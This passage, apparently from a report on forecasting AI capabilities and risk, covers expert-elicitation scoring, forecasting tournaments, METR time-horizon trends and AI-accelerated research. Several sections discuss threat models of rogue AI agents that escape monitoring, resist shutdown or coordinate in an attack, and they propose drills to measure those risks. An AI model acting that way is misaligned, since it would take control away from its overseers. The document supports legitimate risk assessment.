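The range for each question normally covers every expert's answers and the true value, plus a margin of 10% at each end. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over that range gets an information score of zero. Analysts average each expert's information scores over the test questions and multiply the average by the expert's calibration score to get the expert's weight.

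Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten test questions about percentages between 0 and 100. Anna typically gives a middle estimate of 50 and a 90% range of 30 to 70. Ben typically gives the same middle estimate but a range of 40 to 60. Two true values fall outside Anna's ranges, one below and one above, and four fall outside Ben's, two below and two above. For each of them, half of the remaining true values are below the middle estimate and half are above it.

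| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True values outside the 90% range | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product of the scores | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |

Ben's ranges are half as wide as Anna's, which doubles his information score, but this doesn't make up for his poor calibration. Suppose the analysts want to estimate the chance that a new valve leaks more than its design allows. Anna says 5% and Ben says 40%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%, compared with 22.5% with equal weights.

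If six true values had fallen outside Ben's ranges, his calibration score would have been about 0.002 and his weight less than half a percent. Calibration scores often differ between experts by several orders of magnitude, but information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, so calibration largely determines the weights. In the usual version of the model, experts below a cutoff get no weight, and the analysts choose the cutoff that gives the combined answer the best score.

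Small differences in calibration scores mean little, however. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) point out that the best possible score on ten questions is 0.83, because ten answers can't divide exactly into 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. They describe two experts whose answers differed only in the middle estimates on four questions. One scored 0.83 and the other 0.39, even though the second expert's middle estimates on those four questions were exactly right. Studies often use about ten test questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 when a workshop lasts a day or more.

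### What the scores have shown

*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a study of what fishing in the Great Lakes would be worth if ocean-going ships had never brought in foreign species. Nobody can observe that, so the researchers asked nine experts. The experts also answered 13 test questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water use in 2006, for which the government later published the answers. Although all nine had strong credentials, their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. With equal weights, their combined answer scored 0.044. The classical model gave weight to only two experts, and their combined answer scored 0.93. The middle estimates were similar either way, but the equally weighted ranges were 34% wider on average.

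Poor calibration scores are common. In 33 studies between 2006 and March 2015, only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Experts also struggle to identify the best forecasters among themselves. In six panels that Colson and Cooke cite, peers' ratings matched years of experience and publication records but not performance. In a reliability assessment for Australia's Department of Defence, the average expert's 90% ranges contained the true value only 36% of the time. Letting the experts discuss and revise their answers improved calibration.

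The way analysts combine experts' answers also matters. If one expert gives a 90% range of 5 to 25, with a middle estimate of 15, and another gives 40 to 60, with a middle estimate of 50, averaging the endpoints produces a range of 22.5 to 42.5. The analyst would report this as a 90% range, but both experts give it only about a 12% chance of containing the truth, assuming each expert's probability is spread evenly within each interval. Averaging the probability distributions instead preserves both experts' views and shows that they disagree. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaging percentiles gave statistically inaccurate answers, at the usual 5% level, in 18 of the 33 studies.

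### Does weighting by performance help?

In the 2017 paper, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies when the same test questions were used to set the weights and score the results. Reusing the questions favours performance weights, so Colson and Cooke used 80% of each study's test questions to set the weights and the other 20% to score the answers, and averaged the results over every possible split.

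Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 1,000 times. The combined score (calibration multiplied by information) was typically 1.4 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when the questions were the same. In one study of experts in San Diego, it was less than half as high with performance weights.

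The improvement came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. On the held-out questions, performance weights had about 75% of the calibration score of equal weights but roughly twice the information. An analyst mainly worried about unexpectedly bad outcomes might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Earlier tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked the prediction for the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the sample to 40.

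Cooke replied that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and the tosses split evenly. The experts deserve equal weight, and together they predict 50%. But if the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favoured heads looks four times as good, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%, which the analyst then tests on the missing tail. The reverse happens with each head, so every test makes performance weights look worse than they are.

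Bolger and Rowe (2015) also questioned performance weighting. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a response in the same journal, objected that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on how experts perform.

Cooke's reply about bias is convincing, but the cross-validation has limits. Cooke developed the model, and the main comparison uses the model's own measure of success. More importantly, the researchers used performance on some test questions to predict performance on others. They could rarely check the answers to the questions the studies were meant to address, because experts are most useful when the answer is unavailable.

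### Panels for reactors and earthquakes

The NRC's next major risk study after the *Reactor Safety Study* was NUREG-1150, which covered five American plants. Critics objected to how a 1987 draft used expert judgement, so the NRC organised a more formal process for the final 1990 version. Experts received training in probability, had time to study each issue, discussed the evidence and then gave their estimates separately. Analysts weighted the experts' estimates equally.

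The NRC's *An Example Risk Calculation* follows one hypothetical accident at the Surry plant in Virginia, in which both outside power and the backup generators fail. Records of earlier equipment failures provided many of the probabilities up to core damage. Experts estimated what would happen after that, such as how much the pressure would rise when molten fuel broke through the reactor vessel, because there was little experience to draw on. Three experts also judged how fast coolant would leak through the pumps' overheated seals. All three used the same event tree for a single pump, and one used a further tree to work out how three pumps would behave together. A Monte Carlo simulation with 200 runs carried the experts' uncertainty through to the final risk.

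Equal weighting can give one extreme expert great influence. In the 1980s, two major studies of earthquake risk at nuclear plants in the eastern United States produced very different average results. Much of the gap came from one of the five ground-motion experts in the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study, who expected far stronger shaking than the others. A committee of specialists responded in 1997 with new procedures for such studies. In the most thorough versions, supporters of competing models defend them in workshops under questioning from a group of evaluators. The evaluators then produce a distribution meant to represent the range of views that well-informed specialists would hold after seeing the evidence. Unlike Cooke's method, which relies on test scores, this approach relies on argument to expose weak models.

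### How forecasts about AI have turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October. They included specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. The organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and persuasive arguments.

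The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%. Months of discussion changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, as the institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Short-term accuracy did little to settle the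 disagreement about extinction risk, because the more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

Surveys of AI researchers suggest the same tendency to expect progress too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that between two surveys held a year apart, the median date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. But the same survey gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, a closely related milestone. Changes in wording alone can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, so these surveys are better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of when anything will happen.

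Experts have sometimes overestimated real-world effects. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. Before seeing the results, specialists in economics and machine learning predicted that the tools would cut task time by nearly 40%. The developers took 19% longer with the tools. The trial was small, and the tools have improved greatly since, but it shows that people can underestimate how well AI will do on benchmarks while overestimating how much it will help at work. The tournament's participants were also too optimistic about some climate technologies, such as cheap green hydrogen.

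Late in 2025, a METR employee informally polled colleagues on how far AI agents' time horizon would rise by the end of 2026. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR's figure for a leading model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was then 2 hours 42 minutes. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that the time horizon would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. They also put the chance that METR would still report a comparable figure at only about 60%, because it had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

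By early December 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the staff were right to expect a large jump. This doesn't settle whether either threshold was passed on METR's measure, and even a clear result would be weak evidence about calibration. If the horizon ends the year between 16 and 32 hours, both average forecasts will have been on the right side of 50%, but so would forecasts of 95% and 5%. The two questions also depend on the same trend, so the second adds much less evidence than an independent question would.

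The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys specialists about AI every month. Its questions cover technical progress and real-world effects, such as AI's electricity use. A panel like this can build a track record much faster than a single tournament. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

### From a benchmark score to a risk

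A forecast of a benchmark score is much more useful to policymakers when it comes with an estimate of the harm that would follow. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) tried to connect the two by asking 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median specialist put the annual chance of one that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, these rates give probabilities of about 3% and 14%.

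Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. But when the institute and the test's developers checked, they found that a model available in April 2025 already had. This was another underestimate of benchmark progress, and policymakers might want to use the same people's estimates of the resulting risk.

Predicting a test score and predicting what malicious people would do with the model require different knowledge, so the mistake about timing doesn't show that the 1.5% was wrong. But we are unlikely to be able to check the 1.5% directly. By the rule of three, rejecting that rate with 95% confidence would take 200 years without such an epidemic, even if nothing else changed. The study, like Murray and colleagues' cyberattack estimates, was about people misusing AI. For a similar study of dangerous AI autonomy, experts would have to estimate how a given test result changes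 the chance that agents start a rogue deployment and keep it running.

### Are extinction probabilities worth anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of extinction risk from AI have no sound basis. They consider three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement.

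Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is ever exactly right, but they think extinction from AI resembles past cases much less than even unusual political events do. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution. Neither comparison provides evidence about whether people will lose control of a highly capable AI system.

Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They can estimate how often the largest asteroids hit the Earth from the relationship between size and frequency. For AI, the unknowns concern technology and government rather than a purely physical system, and there is no comparable theory.

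Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that scoring a forecaster's record can't show whether they exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who assess separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except when the true probability is below 1%, in which case they give 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that under the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

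The result depends heavily on this set-up, in which only 1% of the events are rare enough for the two forecasters to differ. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent rare events and none of them happens, the rule of three shows that those probabilities were too high on average. Tail forecasts can therefore be tested when there are hundreds of comparable events, as there are for equipment failures and perhaps for minor AI incidents. There are not hundreds of comparable events for human extinction, so their conclusion still holds for the case they care about.

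They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is very powerful are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but the tournament's AI forecasts that could be checked underestimated progress. That doesn't show that the extinction estimates were too low, because faster progress can also bring better defences.

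Some organisers of forecasting tournaments share part of this criticism. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. One remedy is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this solves only the problem of slow feedback, since a group with no good evidence can still agree.

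Sarma and colleagues defend a more modest use of forecasts, in which governments prepare for several possible AI futures, much as military planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. This avoids relying on exact numbers, but governments still need at least a rough sense of which futures are more likely to decide how much to spend preparing for each one. Publishing numerical estimates at least lets others see and challenge those judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts to justify costly restrictions that they can't explain to the public, but not to forecasts as research or to companies using them privately.

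The argument against expert probability estimates is much weaker for narrower questions, such as the chance that a particular company's monitoring would miss a rogue agent. Testers can stage attempts and count how many the monitoring misses. An expert can start from that evidence and estimate how a real attempt would differ, and other people can examine the reasoning. The less closely testers can reproduce the event in question, the more the argument applies.

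### Choosing test questions for an unprecedented event

Cooke's method is useful only if skill at the test questions carries over to the real ones. Colson and Cooke report that it doesn't for general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice. Experts answer these no better than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they will do in their own field. Hanea and Nane recommend test questions that ask for predictions in exactly the field and format of the real question. They consider predictions from a neighbouring field, or past facts from the same field, reasonable substitutes.

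Skill at one kind of judgement may not carry over to another. In a couple of studies, experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. This is a serious problem for the rogue-deployment tree, because its result depended heavily on whether the defences tended to fail together. A panel could estimate each defence's failure rate accurately and still get the overall result badly wrong.

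Next year's benchmark scores are convenient questions for testing experts because the answers are clear and arrive soon, but they mainly test whether an expert can predict capability. Forecasting a rogue deployment also requires predicting what agents will attempt, how quickly staff will respond and whether a shutdown will work. Colson and Cooke note that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour.

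Benchmark scores also tend to rise together. Suppose a forecaster gives ranges for ten benchmarks, and progress is so fast that every result exceeds the forecaster's 95th percentile. The calibration score would be less than one in a trillion because it counts ten separate mistakes, even though a single misjudgement about the pace of progress may explain them all. Another forecaster who happened to guess the pace correctly would get nearly all the weight for that one guess.

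AI companies could supply test questions that are closer to the target.

| Test question | What it helps to judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What will the next model score on a hacking benchmark? | Capability | Says little about what the model will attempt |
| In what share of reruns of a real incident will the model continue its attack? | Propensity | The model may recognise the simulation |
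| How many of 50 hidden, harmless agents will staff find within a day? | Detection | Staff may be expecting an exercise |
| How long will staff take to stop every copy of an agent in a drill? | Shutdown | The agent in the drill may not resist |
| When staff miss a hidden agent, how often does the shutdown drill fail too? | Dependence between defences | Needs many exercises to produce enough cases |

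Experts would make predictions before each exercise, and independent analysts would score those predictions. To fit Cooke's model, the experts should predict quantities, such as a number of agents or hours, because yes-or-no questions need a different version of the score and many more answers.

Cooke and Goossens, whom Colson and Cooke cite, say that an ideal subject for expert judgement is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans. It could be measured in principle but not ethically, and animal tests give experts some evidence to work from. At the other extreme, they say, experts have nothing useful to offer on the behaviour of a god. Shutdown drills make the risk from today's agents more like the toxicity question. The drills are much less informative about a future agent that can do things no agent in a drill has done, because the experts' scores would all come from weaker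 systems.

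## Extrapolating capability trends

Forecasters can estimate how capable AI agents will be in a year or two by measuring the agents' ability over time and extending the trend. People have done this with other technologies for decades. The best-known example is Moore's law, the engineer Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

### How fast forecast errors grow

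Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm y changes by a fixed amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock n:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

On a logarithmic scale, a fall from $100 to $90 counts the same as a fall from $10 to $9. The model's forecasts also don't return to an old trend line. If a bad year leaves solar panels 20% more expensive than expected, the next forecast starts from that higher price.

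To forecast τ years ahead, an analyst averages the yearly changes over the past m years and projects that average forward. New shocks then push the cost away from the forecast. If each shock has variance K², τ of them together have variance K²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it is an average of only m noisy changes, so it has variance K²/m. The same mistake recurs in every year of the forecast, which multiplies its variance by τ². The expected squared error is therefore about

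K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The table uses ten years of data and typical yearly shocks of 20% (K = 0.2).

| Years ahead (τ) | Error from new shocks (τ) | Error from the estimated drift (τ²/m) | 95% range around the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | a factor of 1.5 either way |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | a factor of 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | a factor of 6 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | a factor of 21 |

The two kinds of error are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from the slope.

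Farmer and Lafond tested this on the past costs of 53 technologies by making forecasts from earlier dates and comparing them with the actual costs. Shocks in neighbouring years were correlated, so the forecasts were less accurate than the simple formula implies. After they accounted for this correlation, the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicted.

The formula assumes that the drift is constant. That was a reasonable approximation for many of the technologies studied, but it is the main point in dispute for AI.

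### METR's time horizon

AI ability has no natural unit, so METR's time horizon measures it in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable times. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

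METR fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes people t hours, the model's odds of completing it are

(h / t)^β.

The odds of success are even when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β describes how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the odds of success on a 1.2-hour task are 10^0.6, or about 4 to 1, which is a probability of about 80%. The model's 80% time horizon is therefore about a tenth of its 50% time horizon.

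METR then plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date. If the points lie close to a straight line, the horizon has grown exponentially, and the slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates. The exponential growth is therefore a finding rather than a product of the method.

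A 12-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent's chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each problem, so an employee who already knows the code might finish a 12-hour task in much less time.

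### From a day's work to a month's

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and found faster growth among recent models. METR published its next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in giving the doubling time from that update as about 3.6 months.

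The last column of the table shows how long it would take to get from a 12-hour horizon to 167 hours, which is a month of full-time work. That is a 14-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings.

| Estimate | Doubling time | From 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 27 months |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days (95% range 107 to 161) | 16 months |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months |
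| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 14 months |

METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. From there, agents would reach a time horizon of one month of work in spring 2028 at the original growth rate, or in spring 2027 at the most recent rate.

The pace has clearly increased since METR's first estimate, but these figures can't show whether it is still increasing. They cover different periods and different tasks, and the fastest of them dates from January. METR found that changing the tasks alone shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

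An analyst has to choose between a long record, which gives a more precise slope, and a short one, which is more likely to reflect current conditions. This choice is likely to affect a two-year forecast more than random shocks do. The horizon grows 11-fold in two years if it doubles every seven months, and 100-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, relied partly on that trend but adjusted it upwards, forecasting a median of 24 hours with a 20% chance of more than 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), written that March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

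According to Faisal, the November update found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is around the top of Cotra's January range and above the 32 hours to which METR's staff had given a 29% chance in their informal poll, but well short of 100 hours. The forecast that extended the long-run trend was too low, while the one revised after a single striking result looks too high so far.

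### Uncertain levels, steadier slopes

The time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a month of work 18 months later starting from the bottom of that range, or five months later from the top.

The range was wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five of those, and none was longer than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR started warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

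In a research note from March 2026, METR also examined how much the results depended on its analysis.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
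| Correct for errors in task lengths | The best models fall by perhaps 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

In the first result, giving a model credit for extra successes lowers its score. This happens because a few careless failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve falls to 50% later. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and almost doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

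The slope of the trend is much less sensitive than the horizons themselves to estimates of how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in November, allowing for uncertainty in those estimates. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

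Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 moves the whole line up a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. That error would shift a forecast date by only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the latest rate. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than it appears. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

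Equal multiples on the chart may not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results from 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could exaggerate the growth since 2024, because some models released that year had horizons under 30 minutes. But it can't explain all of the growth, because horizons have also risen quickly above 30 minutes. METR's estimates rose from 1 hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to over 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, a doubling every 3.7 months.

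### Work that is hard to grade

METR chose mostly tasks whose answers a program could check. Developers use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Models may therefore improve faster on these tasks than on others.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks in the November update that need judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models are improving at this second task, though, and METR rated newer ones "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a few verbal ratings are not enough to estimate a doubling time.

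A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good results on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. All six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that their agents complete for staff. METR has not measured every model, so Naam converts scores on Epoch's index into equivalent METR horizons. At 80% success, those horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's.

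The gap is even larger when Naam uses the best model from any company as of 1 September. The converted 80% horizon is then 26.7 hours, while the internal figures come to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam discusses several objections, including that the index may be a poor basis for estimating METR horizons. Another is that Anthropic, which has published less internal data, may be far ahead of the other two companies. The comparison with the best model would then partly measure the difference between companies.

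Some of the internal tasks may also be impossible, which could matter a great deal at 80% success. Suppose 15% of the tasks that staff give to agents can't be done, perhaps because the instructions are wrong. An agent then has to complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. On a curve with β = 0.6, the task length at which an agent completes 94% is a tenth of the length at which it completes 80%. Impossible tasks alone could therefore account for a tenfold gap, but not a 33-fold one.

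METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work, so a large gap doesn't contradict its measurements. The gap does show that a 27-hour horizon isn't enough reason to give an agent a 27-hour project. If internal horizons were growing as fast as those METR measures, a 33-fold gap would mean they lag by about 18 months.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This finding would be more damaging to the trend, because the gap would keep widening if the slower growth continued. But four months is a very short record. If it is used to forecast a year ahead, error in the estimated slope accounts for three quarters of the expected squared error in Farmer and Lafond's formula.

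### When AI speeds up AI research

A trend line reflects the conditions that produced it, including who does the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of their successors. METR staff spent 11 weeks on the study, had access to internal data, and conducted about 15 interviews with employees.

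METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4.

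*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

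The time-horizon chart doesn't show progress doubling in speed. The longest horizon grew from about five hours in late 2025 to about a working week a year later. That is roughly three doublings, which isn't clearly faster than before. Both results could be right, since the chart covers all developers and METR changed the tasks during the year. But the difference between them is a reason to treat "twice as fast" as an estimate for one company on one index.

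If the estimate is right, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on the computing power used in training and on how efficiently the software uses it. If better software used to supply 60% of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to work about seven times as fast.

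Cotra's own range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten now that the easier ideas are used up. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain. That agreement is weak support, since people judge their own productivity poorly and Cotra's model is very simple.

This kind of feedback makes a fixed trend line unreliable, because each improvement in AI can bring the next one sooner. Progress can also slow, because ideas get harder to find, experiments take time, and developers can't keep increasing the share of their computing power that goes to reinforcement learning. The table starts from a 12-hour horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time, and shows what happens if each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

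| Target | Each doubling 10% quicker | Constant rate | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 12 months | 14 months | 16 months |
| 12,000 hours (six working years) | 23 months | 36 months | 57 months |

The three paths are almost indistinguishable for the first year, especially given how uncertain the horizons are, but they are almost three years apart by the second target. If each doubling kept taking 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many would fit into 36 months. That is impossible, so this path would have to bend somewhere, but past data don't show where.

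METR compared several curves in its original paper and found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a fixed date. But the data ended in March 2025, before the acceleration at Anthropic. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different predictions of where it levels off.

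Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies AI far beyond human ability within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time. This makes such rapid progress more credible than it was a year ago, but failing to find a bottleneck in one company's heavily redacted data is only modest evidence that none exists.

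### From task length to danger

A trend in time horizons predicts performance on tasks. To predict harm, an analyst also needs to know what level of performance makes the harm possible, and whether agents would attempt the harm and get past the defences. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) kept these questions apart, agreeing with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, even though the models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

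Nobody knows what time horizon an agent would need to sustain a rogue deployment. Agents may already have it if it is 40 hours, but if it is 4,000 hours, they are 6.6 doublings away, which is two years at the latest rate. This uncertainty is larger than the 13-month gap between the results that METR's first and latest rates give in the calculation for a month of work, and measuring the trend better would not reduce it.

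The 50% level has no special connection with danger either. On the curve with a 12-hour horizon and β = 0.6, the chance of completing a 167-hour task is already 17%. GPT-5's results suggest that agents succeed consistently at some tasks and never at others, so much of the 17% may be the share of 167-hour tasks that the agent can do, rather than about a one-in-six chance on each try. A rogue deployment could be one of the tasks it can do, or one at which it would fail however many times it tried.

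METR's tasks also lack an opponent. Nobody changes a program to stop an agent from debugging it, but a security team would respond to an agent resisting shutdown by trying to stop it. On the other hand, METR tests how well an agent does on one coherent task, while hundreds of agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. Cotra observes that people usually split projects lasting months into smaller pieces. If agents learn to do this well, a group of them could complete a project much longer than any one agent's horizon.

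Risk can also grow much faster than ability. The invented tree for a rogue deployment had four defences that each failed 10% of the time. If doubling the time horizon raised each failure rate to 15%, the chance of all four failing would rise fivefold, even if the failures were independent. If developers improved the defences at the same pace, that chance might not rise at all.

A capability trend is still useful for deciding when defences have to be ready. For example, a company might need nine months to build and test a shutdown system for agents that can do a month of human work. If the current horizon is one working week, such agents are two doublings away, which would take about seven months at the latest rate and 14 at the original one. At the latest rate, the company would be too late even if it began today. It could wait five months only if it were confident that progress would return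 to the original rate.

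## Predicting when a new ability will first appear

Forecasters can extend a trend in time horizons because even weak models complete some tasks. No such trend exists for an ability that no system has shown, so forecasters need some other quantity that changes before the ability appears. Physicists had such a quantity when they built the first nuclear reactor in 1942.

### The approach to the first chain reaction

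When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the one before. Uranium also emits a few neutrons spontaneously. If k is below 1, each of these starts a chain that dies out, and the average number of neutrons in the chain is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

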